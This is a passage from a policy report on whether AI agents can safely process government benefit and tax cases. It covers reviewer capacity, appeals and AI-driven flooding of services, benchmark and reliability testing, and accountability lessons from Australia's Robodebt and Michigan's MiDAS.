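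Suppose an agent prepares 50,000 renewals a month, and the agency has 20 experienced reviewers who can each spend 100 hours a month checking them, or 120,000 minutes in total. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers needed just under 5 minutes to check only the income in a case, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

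| Type of review | Minutes per case | Cases checked a month | Share of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A look at everything | 2.4 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Income only | 5 | 24,000 | 48% |
| Broader check | 7.5 | 16,000 | 32% |
| Working through the renewal again | 20 | 6,000 | 12% |

The agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every renewal, but reviewers would have only half as long for each one as a check of income alone takes. The agent's output could double without new staff, but the time per renewal would then fall to 72 seconds unless the agency hired more reviewers.

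Agencies can instead choose which cases to check. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to do this for SNAP, with reviewers checking caseworkers' decisions before payment. A statistical model could rank cases by risk, a language model could flag specific discrepancies in the documents, or the agency could use both. In 27 states and districts, the simulated error rate started at or above the 6% penalty threshold. The combined method brought 26 of them below it. Ranking by risk alone brought 25 below it, but typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. Flags alone brought only 19 below it, because many errors, such as undeclared jobs, don't show up in the file.

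Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 renewals are wrong. If reviewers spend all 2,000 of their hours checking the income in 24,000 random cases and catch half the errors in them, they correct 600. Now suppose 1,500 of the errors are visible in the documents. Under Chohlas-Wood's assumptions, the language model flags 80% of those, one flag in five is false, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors they are shown. They would correct 960 errors in 125 hours and could spend the rest of their time searching unflagged cases.

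The simulation uses real records of SNAP errors, but the accuracy of the flags is an assumption. A flagging model that was a copy of the agent would probably miss many of the agent's errors. Like the official error rate, the records leave out people whom a state wrongly refused, so an agency that targeted its reviews this way would need a separate sample of refusals.

The Dutch model and this one both rank people by risk, but a high score has different consequences. In the SNAP design, a colleague checks the agency's own work, and mistakes in the applicant's favour are corrected too. For Dutch parents, a high score started a search for faults that could cost them a year's allowance.

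### Appeals as a late check

An appeal starts only if the affected person asks for it, often after payments have stopped. Its great advantage over internal checks is that the claimant knows things that aren't in the file. Michigan's agency noted that facts it never had often emerge at hearings. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's appealed decisions of all kinds, although it had stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Some of those appeals may have concerned older decisions, and people with good cases are more likely to appeal, so 41% is not the agency's overall error rate.

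Appeals revealed very little of the scale of MiDAS's errors. They resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that nobody appealed in the other 62,784 cases, and that about 44,000 of those findings were wrong. An agency that judged the system by successful appeals would have missed nearly all the people it wrongly accused. People don't appeal when they never receive the notice, don't understand it, or can't face the paperwork. The 2024 Dutch inquiry recommended making legal aid available to more people.

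### When claimants have AI too

AI tools can now write an appeal in minutes, so many more people may use this check. That would have been good in Michigan. But tribunals have a limited number of judges, and most tribunals planned for few appeals.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs of agentic flooding in 12 countries. They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI tools, that puts a service under substantial strain. Starting from 2,288 candidate services, they used language models to search for evidence and checked the results themselves. They kept a case only if officials or another credible source had blamed AI for the change. This left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, including 19 in courts and legal services and nine in benefits and social protection.

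Most cases were fairly simple. In 87%, people had used a language model to write text and then handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The more serious cases included objections in the Netherlands to the official property valuations used for tax.

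The study can't establish how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, just 25 of the 84 have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They also describe the strain so far as moderate, but even a moderate increase can create a serious backlog at a tribunal that is already at capacity. If a tribunal decides 400 appeals a month and the number arriving rises by 55%, from 400 to 620, it falls behind by 220 a month. After a year it has 2,640 cases waiting, which is more than six months' work and too long a wait for someone whose rent money has stopped.

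Governments can act fastest by making it harder to apply or appeal. They had done so in 14 of the cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. A $50 fee might stop a company that files appeals in bulk for a share of the proceeds, but it would also stop the cleaner. The Dutch government chose a narrower remedy for some of the tax objections, preventing intermediaries from collecting fees on them.

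In 21 cases, governments responded with AI tools of their own, mostly for a single step such as sorting submissions or detecting forged medical certificates. An agent that condensed a 4,000-page letter into its five actual complaints would save a judge days. But it could also leave out the complaint that mattered, and the judge, like any reviewer who sees only a summary, might not notice.

An agency should find out whether the new appeals have merit before it discourages them. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the German claimants had become more likely to win. If the success rate holds steady while the number of appeals doubles, the agency has been making twice as many errors as it knew about. Grouping the appeals by employer, rule or data source would then help more than deciding them faster. If 300 people from one warehouse are disputing the same misreading of their payslips,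 one correction can settle their cases and protect colleagues who never appealed.

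## Can agents be shown to be reliable enough before they are used?

Reviewers and appeals catch only some mistakes, so before an agency gives an agent real cases, it needs to know how often the agent will be wrong. Public tests can't yet show this. On the tests closest to this work, the best AI models of late 2026 lose about a quarter of the marks on food assistance questions and get at least one important entry wrong in more than a third of tax returns. An agency can learn more by running an agent on its own cases without letting the agent's decisions take effect, as long as the agency doesn't assume that its own past decisions were right.

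### What a test would have to show

In the cleaner's renewal, the agent has to reach the correct outcome under the law, which may differ from what the old software would have paid. It also has to follow the correct procedure. Stopping her payments before her deadline to reply would be wrong even if she turned out not to qualify. Testers therefore need to examine the agent's steps as well as its answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this for agents in general, and adds that most of their failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which an average score would not show.

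People in the same situation should get the same result. To check this, testers can run one case several times, then rerun it after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name or the order of her documents. Consistent results can still be wrong, as many were when MiDAS consistently applied its rule about unanswered questionnaires.

The test should also measure cost, including the time staff spend on cases the agent hands to them. It should include cases with missing records, where a safe agent asks for the document or enters "unknown" instead of guessing.

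### Why most public benchmarks don't help

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used research on public administration to work out what a benchmark needs before a government can rely on it. They concluded that the tasks should be realistic, specific to the public sector, and linked so that later steps depend on earlier ones. The results should include the agent's cost and a measure of fairness between groups of people.

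Researchers searched for papers on agent benchmarks and used a language model to rate more than 1,300 of them. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% reported a fairness measure, 20.7% reported cost, and one reported both. Eight tested linked steps in public-sector work, but these covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security. None covered benefits, tax or licensing.

The language model's ratings are rough. In a sample of papers that the researchers also rated by hand, the model classed 27% as testing linked steps, while the researchers classed 9% that way. The model rated 15% as relevant to the public sector, compared with the researchers' 24%, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Its ratings matched theirs much better on cost and fairness, and those two criteria alone exclude nearly all the papers.

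### How current models do on benefits and tax

Newer tests come closer to casework. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* has 459 question scenarios about SNAP food assistance, with marking schemes validated by policy experts. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 invented tax returns and withholds some facts, so the agent has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* covers corporate tax research. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) is about mortgages, but it includes matching payroll deposits to an employer's records, which is much like checking a benefit claimant's income. For licensing, the nearest equivalent is *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests whether models can apply eligibility rules, including some for British citizenship.

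| Task | Best published result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about food assistance | Claude Opus 5: 76.9% | Vals AI |
| Complete a tax return, asking for missing facts | Claude Opus 5.5: every checked entry right in 64.0% of returns. Claude Fable 5.1: final outcome right in 81.8% | DAPLab |
| Research a corporate tax question | Claude Fable 5.1: 77.6% | Vals AI |
| Check a mortgage application | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% | DAPLab |
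| Apply the English-language rule for British citizenship | All frontier models tested: 100% | *Confidently Wrong* |

Models are improving quickly. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models got fewer than a third of simplified federal returns right, even when given all the information. Claude Fable 5 was the best model on the food assistance test in June 2026, but its score of 70.4% on the current version is more than six percentage points behind the October leader.

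Being able to ask follow-up questions helped models most on that test. In June, they averaged 28% when they had to answer at once, 53% when they could ask questions, and 58% when they could also search the web. They did badly where the answer depended on a local office's unpublished procedures, on recent changes in the law, or on several rules at once. An agency could give its agent the internal manuals that these models lacked, so it might well score above 77%. But the test covers advising the public, and deciding a case also requires handling records and following procedure.

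The tax results give some support to leaving calculations to a rules engine. In corporate tax, the best model scored 88% on calculations, but no model scored above 74% on working out which rules and rulings apply. A rules engine can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to establish which facts and rules are relevant.

Errors can also cluster. In TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. An agency that knew this could send every return claiming that deduction to an official.

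Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 48.8% on the citizenship rule that the frontier models applied perfectly, about what random guessing would score on a yes-or-no question. That rule was fairly simple, however, and the full title of *Confidently Wrong* reports an "exception chain collapse" in frontier models. This is a concern for benefits law, where exceptions often have exceptions.

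Cheap models aren't always so weak. On the food assistance test, MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9% and cost $0.08 per test. Claude Opus 5 made eight fewer errors per hundred answers, but it cost $3.95 per test and took half an hour. If a renewal cost the same as one test, 50,000 renewals a month would cost about $4,000 with MiMo and $197,500 with Opus. An agency might accept the extra errors to save that much money.

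### Right once or right every time

Most of these scores don't show whether a model would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

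Repetition alone would produce much of that drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

The 86% figure is not an estimate of how well an agent would handle benefits cases, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the models answered without the tools an agent would have. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text. The result is therefore more worrying for scanned forms, which may have smudged dates or ticks between boxes, than for typed records.

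Repeated runs are still worth the expense because they can show whether an agent fails on the same cases each time. Suppose two agents each get 3% of test cases wrong, one always on the same kind of case and the other at random. A single run gives both the same score. An agency can send the kind of case the first agent gets wrong to staff, but it can't do this with the second agent because its errors follow no pattern.

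In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 performed when they ran each task five times. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where an agent has to follow company policy while changing bookings and issuing refunds. An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent behaves predictably, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy.

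Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, although reliability on τ-bench improved moderately. The newest models broke the rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which in a benefits office would mean a wrong payment or debt. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may understate what agents can do now.

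Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether an agent's stated confidence could be used to tell its successes from its failures. Plans to have officials handle only the exceptions depend on this. Stated confidence had generally become a better guide in customer service, but not on a broader test of web browsing and file handling, where some of the newest models did worse.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that the typical model solved 94% of a set of school maths problems, but failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved. Claimants describe losing a job in far more ways than a test writer is likely to think of.

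### Twenty steps in a row

An agent might need 20 steps to process a renewal, from finding the right file to sending the right notice. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A small change in *p* can therefore greatly change the number of people affected.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | Failures in 50,000 renewals | All 50 steps succeed |
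|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | about 9,100 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 990 | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 100 | 99.5% |

To get 99% of renewals entirely right, an agent would need to be 99.95% reliable at each step. Some errors, such as a misspelt note in the file, may not change the outcome, but a wrong income figure at step 4 can make every later step wrong.

Checks and retries help a great deal. Suppose each step is 99% reliable, and a program checks each result, catching 90% of failures and never rejecting a correct result. If the agent gets one more try whenever the program catches a failure, each step succeeds 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 99.89% of the time, and the share of renewals with no failures rises from 82% to 98%.

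This assumes that the second try is independent of the first. If half of the failures have a cause that persists on the second try, such as a payslip with an unusual layout, the retry fixes only the other half, and the figure falls to about 89%. The check is still useful if the agent hands the case to a caseworker when the second try also fails. If the check catches the repeated error, about 2% of renewals go wrong unnoticed, while 8% or 9% go to a caseworker.

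Trying a different model may not help either. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 16% of items in all three runs, before a newer model was added. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that when five or more models failed a visual task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. These percentages don't carry over to casework, but Vals AI found a similar pattern in food assistance, where weak and strong models mostly struggled with the same stages of the process.

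The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic when failures share a cause. If the failures at every step come from the same 1% of files, perhaps those with illegible scans, then 99% of renewals succeed instead of 82%, but the same people suffer every error. If they are mostly people who fill in forms by hand, the agency has a fairness problem that its average score does not show.

### What the IRS didn't know about its chat tools

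Agencies don't always test even simple tools. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined the chat tools that the IRS offers to people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. One is a chatbot that can transfer people to a live chat with an employee.

In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot and found 29 responses that needed improvement, equal to 14% of the paths. Some had broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate response. Searching for "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some searches returned programming code. The Spanish version had no search box.

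The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without ever having assessed whether its chat tools were accurate or effective. Officials had credited chatbots with reducing phone calls, but the agency's data were not good enough to support such an assessment. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, when the system allowed three. About 54% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 appeared to end unresolved, but the records counted some chats twice. After an automated session, the chatbot asked taxpayers whether the information had helped, but the IRS neither collected nor reviewed their answers.

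These failures are poor evidence about AI agents, because the chatbot gives preprogrammed responses and doesn't use generative AI. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the papers they reviewed on government AI drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. People don't always do better than software, either. *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA's inspectors failed to get full assistance on 30 of 91 visits to IRS walk-in centres.

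The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and says it has fixed the broken links and inadequate search responses. The lack of measurement is more relevant to agents than those faults. The IRS expanded a scripted chatbot without checking its answers, and it would have to work quite differently to test an agent that builds fraud cases.

### Running an agent without letting it decide

In shadow running, an agent works through real cases and records what it would have done, while the existing process makes the actual decisions. An agency can quickly test the agent on thousands of past cases, but in live cases the agent has to work with the file as it stands that day, when some information may not have arrived. Staff shouldn't see the agent's answer before they decide, because it may influence their decision.

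Scoring an agent by how often it agrees with official decisions can mislead, because those decisions may be wrong. An agent that agreed with every fraud finding MiDAS made without human involvement would have scored 100%, even though 85% of those findings were wrong.

Researchers have had the same problem with their own tests. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Models' accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks. Their confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits and revises tests of policy-based decisions. As its title suggests, an agent can lose marks on such tests for applying the policy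 correctly.

Suppose an agency tests an agent on 10,000 old yes-or-no decisions. Officials got 90% of them right, the agent gets 95% right, and their errors are independent.

| | Officials were right | Officials were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 8,550 (agree) | 950 (disagree) |
| Agent is wrong | 450 (disagree) | 50 (agree) |

The agent agrees with officials in 8,600 of 10,000 cases, so it seems to be wrong 14% of the time if their decisions are treated as correct, even though it makes half as many errors as they did. To discover that it makes fewer errors, experts would have to review the 1,400 disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. They would also need to sample the agreements, because the agent and officials are both wrong in 50 of them. There could be hundreds more of these shared errors if both had relied on the same misleading wage averages.

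The SNAP cases that states already re-examine to calculate their error rates would make a good test set because their answers have been checked. The agency should also test the agent on a separate sample of refusals. It should remove the earlier official's calculations from each file, since these could influence the agent's decision. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* tests whether amounts presented as already solved affect a model's later decision, and old case files contain many such amounts.

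Shadow running can't test steps that depend on someone's reply. If the agent would have written to the cleaner's employer, nobody sends the letter, so nobody learns whether the reply would have changed the result. A simulated claimant, like the taxpayer in TaxLab, can fill part of this gap, but simulated claimants tend to answer the question they were asked, while real claimants may not reply or even read the letter.

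### How many cases are enough?

If an agent makes no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 cases without an error suggest a rate below 1%, and 3,000 suggest one below 0.1%. Even a perfect score on TaxLab's 55 returns would be consistent with a true error rate of about 5%. The same limit applies separately to each group the agency cares about. A random sample of 3,000 renewals might include only 30 from people who are homeless, which is far too few to show that the agent treats them properly.

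The pass mark should depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, and raise them as it gains autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could be useful for collecting the cleaner's wage records, because a caseworker can look for whatever it missed, but it shouldn't be able to stop her rent money. None of the published scores on benefits or tax would justify that power, though they come from general-purpose models and an agency's own agent might do better.

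A good result also applies only to the arrangement the agency tested. HMRC's pilot had experienced staff and an early payroll check, so it was a poor guide to a rollout that had neither. A new model, a reworded instruction or a change to the wage file could likewise make an agent's earlier test results a poor guide to its later performance. The agency should keep a set of test cases that the vendor never sees, and rerun them after every such change before the agent returns to live work.

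## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong?

Testing can't catch every error, so even a good agent will sometimes stop the wrong person's payments. Someone then has to explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences. In past failures this took years or never fully happened. Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised unlawful debts against about half a million people, although its own lawyers had doubted the method before the scheme began. More than a decade later, an anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials but referred neither for prosecution. In Michigan, courts let people sue the state and two of its contractors over MiDAS, but gave immunity to the last two officials left in the case.

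### How Robodebt calculated debts

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid it, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the two departments came to run an unlawful scheme for about four years. Most of this account comes from the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

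DHS had long compared the earnings recipients declared with the pay employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for more precise figures.

In 2015 DHS began to replace this with a process that needed far fewer staff. It planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this process.

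The software showed the recipient the employer's total online and prompted them to explain the discrepancy. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the total, the software spread the money evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the fortnightly average was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

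### A false debt from true figures

A simplified, invented benefit rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose the benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150. A shop worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims the benefit and truthfully declares no income. She receives the full $700 each fortnight and owes nothing.

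Her employer correctly reports that she earned $26,000 in the year. Dividing that by 26 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job.

| | Income per fortnight on benefit | Cut in benefit per fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| What averaging assigns | $1,000 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 | $5,525 |

Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,077.50. Answering honestly wouldn't protect her. If the screen asked her to confirm that she earned $26,000 from this employer, she would truthfully say yes, and the debt would follow. The Royal Commission found that real recipients did this, because nobody warned them what the software would do with their answer.

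Averaging would have given the right result if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. But people usually claim income support because their earnings have fallen or are irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people DHS used it on. Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

### How recipients came to carry the burden of proof

Under the old process, DHS had to establish that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, it treated the averaged figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. Recipients often had to find payslips up to five years old, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS could have demanded the records itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

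DHS also had evidence that many people would not reply, since only about 40% of recipients made contact in its 2015 pilots. It still sent notices to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients had no reason to check. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

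### The warnings that didn't stop it

Before the scheme started, DSS's in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required DHS to use actual fortnightly income. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates this advice to November 2014. In February 2015, DHS told ministers in a written brief that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should develop the plan and work on the legal changes.

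By 3 March the warning had disappeared. The proposal that Cabinet approved didn't mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that DHS would keep assessing income as before, which was false.

In early 2017, newspapers ran many stories about false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry. DSS obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that DHS could rely on averages "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or court decision to support this. DSS gave it to the Ombudsman but at first withheld the 2014 advice.

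When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed it over and said that DHS had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the tax office's figures. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because the original plan would also have let them do so. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 accepted that the scheme's rules matched the law, and ministers cited it against critics for the next two years. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

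Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS followed each ruling in the individual case, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders were unlikely to notice the pattern. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS draft advice that the method was unlawful, but nobody asked the firm to finalise the advice or acted on it.

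Two court cases ended the scheme. In the first, DHS recalculated the recipient's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling, but it also asked the government's Solicitor-General for advice. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averages could not establish a debt without other evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, and the Federal Court declared in the second case, Amato, that such averages could not prove a debt.

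### What the government paid back

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,960 per person, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Carney treats the second figure as covering both refunds and cancelled debts, so adding the two would probably count the refunds twice.

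Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020. The settlement fund was A$112 million, including legal costs, according to BTW Media. Some recipients later argued on appeal that this was inadequate, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Carney puts the full cost of the second settlement at A$548.5 million.

Most people therefore got their money back, and many will get some compensation for the harm. But taxpayers bore the cost, and none of these payments established who was responsible.

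### Six referrals and two findings

In 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a confidential chapter of its report. The NACC at first decided not to investigate. The NACC's watchdog then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. A deputy commissioner eventually held 35 days of private hearings.

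The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, told two DSS officials in 2015 that the plan would not involve averaging, when he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, or tried to.

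The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison, DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell, DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino and DSS official Catherine Halbert. It noted that Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in the budget submission for Morrison's portfolio. Ministers mostly worked from short summaries, and the NACC thought Morrison could rely on his officials' assurance that the plan needed no new law.

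The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It has to be satisfied only on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can also compel witnesses to answer questions, and a criminal court could not have used the key admissions the NACC obtained. Its investigation helped Australia learn more about what happened but made it somewhat harder to punish anyone.

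### What individual responsibility can and can't do

Both findings are about deceiving other officials. The NACC did not find that anyone acted corruptly by raising a false debt, failing to check the law or ignoring the tribunal. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but noted that such maladministration is often not corruption.

The distinction is fair to individuals, since incompetence is not dishonesty, but it also means that the threat of a corruption finding does little to prevent the failures behind most of the harm. The NACC traced Withnell's conduct partly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law, their failure to involve DHS's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from above. An official who never asks a lawyer whether a scheme is legal can't lie about the answer, so officials also need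 a duty to ask.

The NACC's preferred remedy is to require a formal opinion from an independent lawyer with any budget proposal of this kind. It thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt unless Parliament had changed the law. The Royal Commission had already recommended stricter rules on legal advice to Cabinet, and the prime minister's department told the NACC in February 2026 that these were in force.

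Individuals were also held responsible very late. Withnell misled the DSS officials in early 2015, and the finding against him came eleven years later, after both he and Wilson had retired from the public service. A finding that late can damage a reputation, but it can't remove anyone from a job where they might do the same thing again.

The two inquiries disagree about who knew what. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which relied heavily on emails and briefs because direct evidence was scarce, thought nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped from the plan. The NACC found that DHS had persuaded Wilson in 2015 that it had been dropped, and that she later discovered this was untrue. If officials had recorded at the time who approved averaging and why, there would have been much less to dispute.

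### Can people hold a vendor responsible?

Contractors designed much of Michigan's MiDAS, so the lawsuits over its false fraud findings tested whether a vendor can be liable for a government's automated decisions. In the federal case, Cahoo v. SAS, claimants sued three contractors and 19 employees of the state's unemployment agency. They argued that the state had taken their property without due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to be heard.

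The court dismissed the claim against one contractor, SAS, for lack of jurisdiction, according to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. It did not decide whether SAS had done anything wrong. The claims against FAST, which built MiDAS, and CSG, which advised the agency and managed the project, went further. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had held that claimants could sue both companies under the federal civil rights law because their work was close enough to acting for the state.

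FAST and CSG argued that the agency had made the decisions. FAST added that MiDAS was not a "person" who could violate anyone's rights. An appeals court had already answered that argument in 2019, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself." In 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to end the case against either company (*Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*).

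The evidence against CSG was fairly strong. The state had relied on CSG's expertise to write a tender requiring software to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended spreading people's earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant provided credible figures. To its credit, CSG had suggested making the questionnaire clearer about fraud, but the agency ignored this.

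The judge thought FAST had less influence over policy, but it had built the system and its letter templates and had promised that they would comply with the law. The judge rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, partly because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software does not count as a representative.

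These rulings allowed a jury to decide whether the companies were responsible. The judge had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, so the federal case covered only a handful of people.

The last two officials escaped liability in 2023, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. US officials are immune from such claims unless they violated a right clearly established by earlier law. The remaining four claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and the appeals court found no earlier case that clearly prohibited this. It didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

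The officials won because the evidence showed that the remaining claimants had lost money in a different way, not because the technology was new. In 2019 the same court had held that established rules against cutting off benefits without a hearing applied whether a computer or a person made the decision.

Suing the state itself worked better. Grant Bauserman's case began when the agency told him he owed $19,910 for benefits and penalties. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund before resolving the protest. Three months later it declared its decisions "null and void" and returned the money.

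In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution, if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weigh several factors before allowing damages, and thought these claims failed it. About 40,000 workers could sue after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the state had violated anyone's rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

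A right to sue the state is probably worth more to claimants than a right to sue a vendor, because they don't have to work out which company wrote which rule, and the state can't go out of business. But if only the state pays, a vendor has little financial reason to object when an agency asks for something unlawful. An agency could change that with a contract that makes the vendor share the cost of errors it caused.

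### Four accountability gaps

These cases involve four problems that need different remedies. Agents would probably make three of them worse, and better logs would help a good deal with only one.

| Accountability gap | Example | Would agents widen it? | Could better logs narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the decision | Arkansas officials couldn't explain their home-care algorithm | Yes | Partly |
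| Nobody has the authority to stop it | Michigan's head of overpayment collection couldn't halt collections | Probably, if staff lose their role in cases | Hardly at all |
| Agencies and vendors divide the blame | FAST and CSG pointed to the agency | Yes, because more companies are involved | Yes |
| Officials mislead oversight bodies | DSS's explanation to the Ombudsman | Unclear | Only about what the software did |

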